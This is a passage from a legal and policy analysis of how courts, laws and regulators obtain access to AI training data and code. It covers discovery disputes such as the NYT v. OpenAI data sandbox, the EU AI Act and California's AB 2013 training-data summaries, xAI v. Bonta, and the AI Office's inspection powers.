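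A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies that prosecutors relied on. Mark Perlin, who created the program and had a financial interest in it, had co-written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. All of them predated the version used against Pickett. The judges called other courts' decisions to admit the program a "house of cards" because each court had relied on the same evidence from the developer.

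Cybergenetics had offered Pickett's experts an inspection at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and no electronic devices. The terms also required them to accept an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach and carry $3 million of insurance. The court found these terms made a meaningful review impossible and instead ordered production under a protective order. The parties then fought over the format and conditions.

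Pickett's lawyers could cite FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed for the same kind of analysis. FST omitted some DNA data. The omission was undocumented, and no validation study had revealed it before a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code in 2016. The lawyers could therefore show what an inspection might find without having seen TrueAllele's code. Chubbs had no such example in 2015. The three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele all heard arguments about faults that independent reviewers had found in comparable software, so one successful inspection can make the next easier to obtain.

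Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him a high risk for reoffending. He could see his answers and scores but not how the program weighted the answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this access satisfied due process, but it required future presentence reports with COMPAS scores to tell judges that the developer kept the method secret and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. Judges who read this warning still can't tell whether a particular score is wrong.

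### Searching OpenAI's training data

*The New York Times* was better placed than Chubbs or Loomis, with a large legal budget and examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In February 2024 it asked OpenAI for a complete list of the items in its training datasets. OpenAI offered an inspection instead. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyer said the company did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently".

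The court ordered a "sandbox", a closed environment where the publishers' lawyers and experts could run their own searches. They had to travel to a room in San Francisco and use OpenAI's laptops. OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for the searches. According to a brief by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers suing OpenAI, there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and OpenAI refused to install some of the software the publishers had sent in advance.

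On 14 November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 person-hours on the search, their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* attributes the disappearance to a change the *Times* had requested to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive where the newspaper was wrongly storing its searches. OpenAI maintains that no data were lost and that the *Times* only had to run the searches again.

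Both sides agree that the folder structure was lost. OpenAI recovered many of the files, but without the original file names and folders, the publishers could not reliably use them to trace where their articles had been used. Whoever was at fault, the publishers had kept their only working copy on a machine that OpenAI controlled. An inspection order could prevent such a loss by requiring a neutral person to keep a daily backup, which would not have to reveal the training data to anyone else.

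The publishers then argued that OpenAI should do the searching, since it knew its own data. They sent it nearly 500 million requests for admission, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI called this unreasonable but agreed to help more if the publishers narrowed their requests. The parties settled on two kinds of search, one for web addresses such as those on nytimes.com and one for sequences of six words from the articles.

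An article of 1,000 words contains 995 overlapping six-word sequences, so a search for those sequences easily finds a complete copy, even on another website. A paraphrase may contain none of them. Changing every sixth word would leave no run longer than five, and the search would miss the article although most of its words remained. The search also misses quotations of fewer than six words. A search by web address can find a rewritten page on the newspaper's own site, but not one that another site has republished or whose address the developer removed while cleaning the data.

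The searches can also produce false matches. Many unrelated articles contain the same six-word stock phrases, so an auditor would have to decide how many matches indicate a copy. An address on nytimes.com shows that OpenAI collected something from that page, but not whether the text remained after filtering or which model was trained on it. The method would work quite well for the 50,000 books, because long, complete texts produce thousands of matches, but it would be nearly useless for checking a claim that the data contain no summaries of the books.

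In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for concealing that it could already search its data. They based the motion on an April deposition of Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness, about an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The publishers say that when they sued, OpenAI had already built tools that searched the training datasets for their content. If so, the sandbox was largely unnecessary. OpenAI had told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers wanted. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company defends the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it spent on discovery. The public version of the publishers' brief redacts most of Monaco's answers, so outsiders cannot judge how well the tools fitted the publishers' request.

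### The fight over chat logs

The training data can show what OpenAI copied, but the publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. In May 2025 Wang (2025), the magistrate judge overseeing discovery in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. She had earlier raised the case of a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to erase the chats. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the continuing duty in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already preserved and keep saving logs linked to domains the publishers had identified.

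The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to do so with users' identities removed. OpenAI (2025) asked her to withdraw the order and let the parties narrow the sample to relevant conversations. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. Wang refused to change the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped.

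Meanwhile, OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, which it had made with an AI tool. Wang called it "unusable". On 22 January, a week before fact discovery ended, OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions. The News Plaintiffs said that this version still hid some of their names and web domains, and that this hampered their searches.

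They also allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals. If the deleted conversations were more likely than the others to contain news articles, the sample would understate how often ChatGPT reproduces them, and a larger sample drawn in the same way would have the same bias.

By June 2023, again according to the publishers, OpenAI already had a set of 78 million conversations from which it had removed users' identities. The court eventually ordered OpenAI to produce that set as well. In May 2026, OpenAI replied that the set had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had apparently spent a year asking for a file they could already open, because no one had told them what it was. An auditor with access to a large collection of unlabelled datasets also needs documentation or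 an engineer who will answer questions.

The case has moved past these disputes without resolving all of them. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to rule on fair use and related claims without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

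### Missing evidence in *Kadrey* and *Workday*

The authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey* received a fair use ruling before they had all the evidence. Meta did not produce the composition of its training data, and the court refused them the raw data behind the examples that Meta used to fine-tune its models after the main training. The court relied on a paper in which Meta had described the raw data as "massive compared to the datasets actually used", and treated this as evidence that producing it would be too burdensome. Meta had made the comparison to explain why it preferred a few good examples to many poor ones.

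Meta's witness testified that the company had found no further details of what it had downloaded from the pirate library LibGen. In April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's download logs from 2022. The authors suing Meta discovered an internal database of approvals for data sources only because another document linked to it, and Meta had never searched that database for evidence. The court allowed more discovery in November 2025, five months after its fair use ruling. The claim that Meta also distributed the books was still pending in March 2026, and better records of the downloads are relevant to it. They would not necessarily have changed the fair use ruling, which depended on market harm.

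In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. His lawyers asked for the data used to test it for bias. Workday answered that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no evaluation data existed, although its own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. The court accepted the answer. Cen and colleagues point out that accepting such an answer rewards a company for not testing, since it then has nothing to disclose.

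Workday had internal audits, but its lawyers had directed them, so it claimed legal privilege over the reports and the selection of data. A protective order does not solve this problem, because it limits who sees evidence that a party must produce, while privilege can excuse the party from producing it. Workday also said that the records of who applied and who was rejected belonged to the employers that use its software, but the employers sent the applicants' lawyers back to Workday, which stores the records on its servers.

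Workday instead offered some of the data used to train the tool. That data may show what the software learned about skills, but not how often it turned down older applicants. An auditor in the same position should first ask for the scores and outcomes, and request the training data only if those results reveal a disparity that needs explaining.

### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test that would require judges to compare such offers with what the other side is trying to prove. It is based on the idea that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, someone who can't see the weights may manage with many queries, the logs and enough computing power.

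In Step 1 the judge compares what each side has in seven respects:

- the model
- the data
- documentation
- logs from its use
- expertise
- computing power
- infrastructure, such as software for running and analysing the system.

The last three get less attention in arguments about transparency, but a novelist with a complete copy of a training dataset could do little with it on a laptop. The test ends here if the person requesting access can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.

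Step 2 sets a baseline, the least access that would let the person reproduce the basic elements of the legal claim. The request passes if

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access.

The benefit is what the person would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the developer's possible loss, adjusted for its likelihood. In Step 3, the developer may offer a substitute, such as a sandbox or a search by a neutral expert, if it is functionally equivalent and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. The developer may even accept an adverse inference, where the court assumes the withheld evidence would have helped the other side.

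Under the proposal, unrestricted queries to the relevant models are the baseline for a publisher whose articles a chatbot has reproduced. A request for the full dataset or the weights would probably fail, but a request to search the dataset might succeed.

The arithmetic is less reliable than it looks because the result can depend on the estimated chance of a leak. Suppose an author wants to search the developer's servers for the 50,000 books. Equivalent queries would cost her $200,000 and expose the developer to an expected loss of $20,000, so the baseline ratio of her cost to the developer's expected loss is 10. Assembling a comparable dataset would cost her $50 million, and a leak of the data mixture would cost the developer $1 billion. If the chance of a leak is 1%, the expected loss is $10 million and the ratio is 5, which is below the baseline, so she loses. If the chance is 0.1%, the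 ratio is 50 and she wins. The judge would have to choose between these two probabilities, mostly on the developer's evidence.

Her search is harder to justify when the baseline is very safe, such as queries to a chatbot that is already public, which create almost no additional risk. If the baseline's expected loss is $200 rather than $20,000, its ratio rises to 1,000, and her search fails even at the lower chance of a leak. The formula also measures benefit by replacement cost instead of usefulness as evidence. Weights score well on benefit because they are extremely expensive to reproduce, even though they contain no list of books. Cen and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can know in advance whether the evidence will prove the claim, but it may direct judges to the wrong material.

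Step 1 does not account for missing records. If a developer has deleted the only logs that could prove a claim, even the developer's own access would not prove it, so the test ends in the developer's favour. The judge would have to turn to Rule 37, which allows sanctions for lost electronic evidence. The harshest sanctions require proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

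Judges could usefully adopt Step 3 without the formula. Workday's training data are not equivalent to records of who was rejected, nor are handwritten notes on a long program equivalent to running it. A developer that cares most about secrecy could concede that the books were in its data instead of letting the other side inspect the data. This would settle the point in the lawsuit, but it would not give the public a count or tell authors outside the case whether their books were included.

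### Why the findings stay secret

Parties exchange most discovery material without filing it in court, and the protective order normally forbids using it for anything but the case. The US Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) that such a restriction on a newspaper did not violate the First Amendment. An expert who finds pirated books in a dataset therefore cannot publish the finding or pass it to a regulator unless the order allows it. When the case ends, the order usually requires both sides to return or destroy what they received. A later auditor then has neither the data nor the search results, and the order still bars the expert from disclosing the finding.

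Even when material reaches the court file, the important parts are often redacted. The New York Times (2026) reports that the public version of Monaco's deposition was largely redacted. *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case* (Whitford, 2025) reports that the results of an earlier sampling of chat logs were also largely redacted. Many cases also settle before trial, where witnesses would have to explain the evidence in public. Cen and colleagues found that disclosure of clear flaws often led to a settlement, so the most damaging findings may be among the least likely to become public.

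Courts can lift some of this secrecy. In New York's federal courts, the public has a strong claim to see documents a party relies on for summary judgment, so the pending motions in the OpenAI case could make more of the evidence public, though a judge can still keep trade secrets sealed. The Ninth Circuit held in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003) that courts should generally let people with related lawsuits use evidence from an earlier one. This could spare a second group of authors a new search of the same dataset, but it does little to help an auditor who is not suing anyone.

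The FST code became public in 2017, when a judge lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. Anyone could then read the program and check the defence expert's criticism. The code belonged to a city agency that was already replacing it, and people had gone to prison partly on the program's results. A developer whose training data are still in commercial use would have much stronger grounds to object.

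## Laws that require developers to publish what they trained on

Two laws require developers to publish a summary of their training data that describes the sources but does not include the data itself. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to generative AI systems available to Californians. These summaries are available to everyone without a lawsuit, but they are less detailed than the evidence from court-ordered inspection, which only a few people see and usually may not repeat.

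### The EU template, field by field

Developers, including those who release their models under open-source licences, must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training.

| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The model and any model it builds on; types of data; size within one of three ranges; kinds of content; languages; latest collection date | Exact size and mixture |
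| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video | Licensors, titles and amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of the crawlers; collection period; types of website; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Other domain names; individual pages and works |
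| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it | Amounts |
| Other sources, e.g. scanned books | A description in prose | Titles |
| Processing | How the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its filters |

The size ranges are very wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a 10,000-fold difference.

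The Commission weighed trade secrets against transparency when it designed the form, and the notice sets out no procedure for redacting a required field. The form requires little information about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the licences. That is reasonable for publishers, but not for auditors or for authors whose publishers signed the deal without telling them. An earlier draft, which the AI Office (2025) presented that January, would have required developers to disclose the size of their licensed data and list large private datasets.

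What the form would reveal about the 50,000 books depends on how the developer obtained them. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. The books contain about five billion words, so as a separate download they would pass that threshold only if the developer's public text datasets held less than about 167 billion words in total. Large developers train on trillions of words, so they could lawfully cover the books in a general description without naming the collection, unless it came inside a bigger dataset, as Books3 came inside the Pile.

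If the developer copied the books from a pirate library's website, the site would probably be among the top 10% of domain names, because few websites hold that much text. A small company has to list only its top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer, but the site would probably still appear. If the developer licensed the books, it would tick a box. If it bought and scanned them, it could write "digitised books" under other sources.

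The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped and trained on content from a domain missing from the list.

### The first published summaries

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. They may leave gaps in these summaries if they cannot find the information or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must give reasons.

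In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no public summary of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five documents against up to 242 questions, such as whether the developer had filled in a field and whether a reader could understand the answer.

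Hugging Face's summary for its model SmolLM3 would help with the test claim. The summary scored 96% for transparency on public datasets, and an auditor can download and search datasets that the developer has named without the developer's cooperation. But SmolLM3 is a modified version of an earlier model that the summary does not describe, so the auditor could not rule out that the earlier model was trained on the books.

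Bielik, a Polish model, has the same gap. It is a fine-tuned Mistral model, and a developer who modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added. Most of Bielik's training history will stay undisclosed until Mistral publishes its own summary.

Bria AI says it trained its model only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data. Its summary earned an A for usefulness. If a developer of text models published a similar summary, an auditor would learn that the developer had licensed some text, but not which books it included. Microsoft's document got the lowest grades, a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information.

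Blankvoort and colleagues graded the documents, not the data behind them. A developer could get an A for a complete, clear and false summary.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and reaches back to systems released since January 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. It has to cover twelve topics, which come down to:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
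- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for the number
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when it collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data.

The law exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) notes that it has no exception for trade secrets. The developer's only protection is the term "high-level", which the law does not define.

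Large developers have interpreted the term loosely. According to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed the required topics without naming any datasets. They listed broad categories such as publicly available information, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. OpenAI disclosed that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright". Anthropic said that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler.

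These summaries would not help with the 50,000 books, because "publicly available information" could describe a government website or a pirate library. It is also doubtful that such a phrase identifies "the sources or owners of the datasets", but nobody appears to have tested this in court. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has requested money for this.

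### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short disclosure that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 while the case continued.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods. One of its examples is legal data. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but a developer that also used a less obvious source such as Justia might gain an advantage, which it would lose once rivals knew.

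xAI made two arguments under the Takings Clause. The more ambitious is that compulsory publication is always a taking, because a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out. The alternative relies on the Supreme Court's *Penn Central* decision of 1978, which weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Monsanto had lost part of its case because it knew the disclosure rules before it submitted its data. xAI replied in effect that it had no such warning, since it started work in early 2023 and legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. It added that the law mainly benefits competitors, since consumers care about how a model performs.

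Hattingh knows of no successful claim that forcing a company to disclose a trade secret is automatically a taking, and he thinks xAI is unlikely to win the first one. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how the filter works. On whether developers could expect secrecy, he notes that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and that in 2023 nobody had relied on the secrecy of AI training summaries for long. He considers the state's position weaker for models released before the law, because their developers can no longer avoid having to disclose by staying out of California.

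xAI also argued that the law compels speech. Under the First Amendment, a law that dictates what a company must say often has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a close fit between purpose and means. xAI called the law an indirect attempt to influence what its models say, and pointed to a legislative analysis about identifying bias. Finally, it argued that the law was too vague, since a developer could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages.

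Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue, because California had declined to rule out enforcement against the company and the threat of it was therefore credible.

On xAI's takings claim, the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. xAI conceded in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Courts let parties file such details under seal, so a company can try to prove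 that it has trade secrets without publishing them.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing between products. The law then faces only intermediate scrutiny, which means the state must show that it directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but to get an injunction it had to be likely to win. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

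xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that xAI had still not named a secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief, which argues for a more relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about products. xAI answered in September that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect.

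The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

The appeal concerns only the injunction, but the judges may have to address how much detail the law requires. If a summary as brief as xAI's is enough, the company by its own account loses no secrets, which leaves little basis for its takings claim. California is more likely to win if it stresses how general the summaries are, but that argument would make it harder for the state to demand detailed ones later.

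### Naming every work

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. In June 2026, legislators were considering the bill for a second year.

The objection is sound if the law requires a complete list. Copyright arises without registration, so developers have no database in which to look up the owner of each of ten billion web pages. But searching a dataset for a particular novel is much easier than identifying everything in it. OpenAI agreed to search its data for articles that *The New York Times* and other publishers supplied. A law could require developers to answer questions about named works without requiring them to catalogue the rest.

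### A subpoena for rights holders

The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer without suing first. An owner would request the subpoena from the clerk of a federal court. She would have to swear that she believes in good faith that the developer trained on her work, and promise to use what she receives only to protect her rights. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it used, or records that identify them. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

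The developer would answer only to the copyright owner who subpoenaed it, and only about her own works, so it would reveal almost nothing about its data mixture. Even a rival that owned copyrights could not use a subpoena to ask about other people's works.

Together, such answers could test the claim about the 50,000 books well. Suppose the developer used 500 of them, so few that a random sample of its dataset would probably miss them all. If the owners of 300 books chosen at random from the collection each asked about their own title, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would be told yes. Someone would have to persuade the 300 owners to take part and share their answers, and the promise about use might make that harder. The method also depends on the developer answering truthfully, because its own staff would run the searches.

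### Presuming that the developer used the work

European proposals rely more on presumptions of use than on subpoenas. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that a developer used protected works if it has not met its transparency duties. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose such an EU law. In France, senators introduced a bill in December 2025 that would require courts to presume use once some evidence made it plausible, such as a chatbot's answer that closely follows a novel. Both chambers of the French parliament would have to approve the bill.

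A presumption gives developers a reason to keep good records, since a developer that deleted its logs would struggle to show that it did not use a book. It also avoids publication, because the developer could show its evidence to the judge in confidence. The burden would be heaviest for a small company that fine-tuned another developer's model and never had the original data.

For an auditor, the main drawback of a presumption is that it can decide a case without establishing what the developer trained on. A developer that would rather pay damages than reveal its secrets could choose not to rebut the presumption. The court would then treat the books as training data, whether or not they were used.

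### Can anyone check a summary?

Rights holders, developers and researchers want different things from these laws. Rights holders want to know which individual works were used, but the EU form does not require that much detail. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* calls the form's practical value to them uncertain, particularly in licensing. Developers fear that detailed disclosure will help competitors. Researchers can often work with less detail than rights holders need. Hattingh suggests that collection dates can reveal where a model's knowledge is out of date, and sources can point to biases or to a risk that someone planted harmful material. Sources can also give reason to suspect that a model was trained on a test's questions, although confirming this requires the data.

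A summary coarse enough to protect secrets can be too coarse to verify. This is largely true of the Californian summaries, since hardly any evidence could contradict a statement that some data "may be protected by copyright". The EU form is easier to check because it requires some facts that outsiders can test. An auditor can search a public dataset once the developer has named it. The owner of a large website can compare the form's list of domain names with the site's own logs, which record visits from crawlers that identify themselves. If the logs show a million downloads by the developer's crawler and the domain is not on the list, the owner has good grounds for a complaint, though the developer may have discarded the pages before training.

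Detail that helps verification does not always help competitors. An alphabetical list of every book collection a developer used, without sizes, would be far more useful for the test claim than the present form, and would still conceal how much of each collection the developer used. The EU could add such a list when it revises the form. The developer would lose some secrecy about unusual sources. That loss matters more for a rare archive it found than for a pirate library its rivals already know about.

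Even a detailed summary cannot confirm that the books are absent from the training data, because an outsider can check only the sources it lists. Finding omissions requires access to the developer's records. In the EU, the AI Office may check whether the developer filled in the form correctly, demand corrections and, from August 2026, fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission states that the AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular content. The AI Office also has wider powers to demand documents and inspect models, which it could use if it suspected that a summary was false. California's AB 2013 does not assign anyone to check the summaries, so the task would probably fall to the attorney general's staff, who would need grounds to investigate.

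## Confidential inspection by regulators, statutory auditors and researchers

Some regulators can inspect a developer's records even if the developer objects that they contain trade secrets. Banks, for example, have long had to open their files to supervisors, who must keep the contents confidential. The same arrangement lets an outsider check AI developers' claims without ending their trade secret protection, though the public learns at most the inspector's conclusion.

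Someone still has to decide which material is secret. Margoni and King (2026) argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the company should have to substantiate its claim of secrecy, and that an authority should then decide and record its reasons so that a court can review them. They base this partly on the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. The EU has put much of this procedure into its AI Act and its Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. California and New York mostly let developers decide what to redact.

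### Training data and source code of high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. National market surveillance authorities, which also check goods such as toys and machinery, enforce most of these rules. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to give these authorities full access, which may be remote, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as the authorities' work requires.

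An authority can demand source code only with a reasoned request and on two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted the tests and checks that the data and documents allow, or found them insufficient.

The Act thus protects code more strongly than data. Maienza observes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how the developer trained it, not in the source code. If so, the Act gives more protection to the less valuable secret. This helps an auditor looking for the 50,000 books but hinders one who suspects an undocumented fault like the one in the DNA program FST. An authority would have to explain why the documents were insufficient before it had seen the code that proved it.

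Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private testing company that a government has authorised. Annex VII of the Act gives notified bodies full access to the datasets where relevant, and access to the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable means of checking have failed. The developer chooses and pays the notified body but can't negotiate this access away, because the statute requires it.

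These powers have little practical effect yet. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in physical products. Even after the rules apply, many companies will be unable to show inspectors all the training data behind their systems, because they build on another company's model. A company that sells a hiring tool based on an OpenAI model, for example, can show an inspector its fine-tuning data, but it has never seen OpenAI's training data. The authority would have to ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to obtain information about the model.

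Since the summer of 2026, the AI Office has also been the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The ChatGPT and Gemini apps fall into the first group. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows that the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over both groups. But the Article 74 right to inspect datasets covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is usually not one.

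### Documents and evaluations of general-purpose models

The Commission has separate powers over the models themselves. The table compares these with the powers over high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who inspects | What they can demand | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Documentation and datasets; source code | Necessary for their tasks; for code, other checks insufficient |
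| Annex VII | Notified bodies | Datasets; trained model and parameters | Relevant to certification; for the model, other means exhausted |
| Article 91 | Commission | Documents the developer must keep, and additional information | Necessary to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | Access to the model, including source code | Answers under Article 91 insufficient, or a possible systemic risk |

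SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* sets out the power to request documents, including the technical documentation required by Annex XI of the Act. That documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned them. This is more than the public summary contains, but the description of sources need not name individual books.

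Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. Its request for access must include reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 mentions only APIs, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, specifies that the European Commission may ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which stops the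 developer from learning the test questions and training the next model to pass.

The regulation's list of possible forms of access doesn't mention training data. The list is open-ended, and some employees can presumably search the data, so the AI Office could argue that employee-level access includes it. A developer could reply that Article 92 concerns access to a model, and that a dataset is not part of a model. The Court of Justice would have to settle the dispute.

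The AI Office would do better to start its search for the 50,000 books with Article 91, which lets it request any information it needs to assess compliance. The developer has a duty to publish an accurate summary, so if the AI Office suspected that a pirate library was missing from the list of domain names, it could ask for the crawler's logs and the complete list, with the amount of text from each domain. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A question about the books that had no link to a legal duty would be harder to justify.

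The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Developers may raise concerns about an expert's independence or competence but cannot veto the appointment.

The independence test may count against some of the best-qualified evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce know the leading models well because they have worked with developers under agreements. Under the regulation, such agreements are a factor to weigh but do not automatically disqualify an evaluator, so the Commission could still appoint these organisations. It could also appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly, without a call for candidates.

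### What inspectors must keep secret

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires everyone who applies the Act, including authorities and notified bodies, to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, explicitly including source code. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, such as revealing illegal activity to protect the general public interest.

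Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it against cyberattacks, and delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these rules to appointed experts, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose security is inadequate. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak but makes the inspection harder to repeat.

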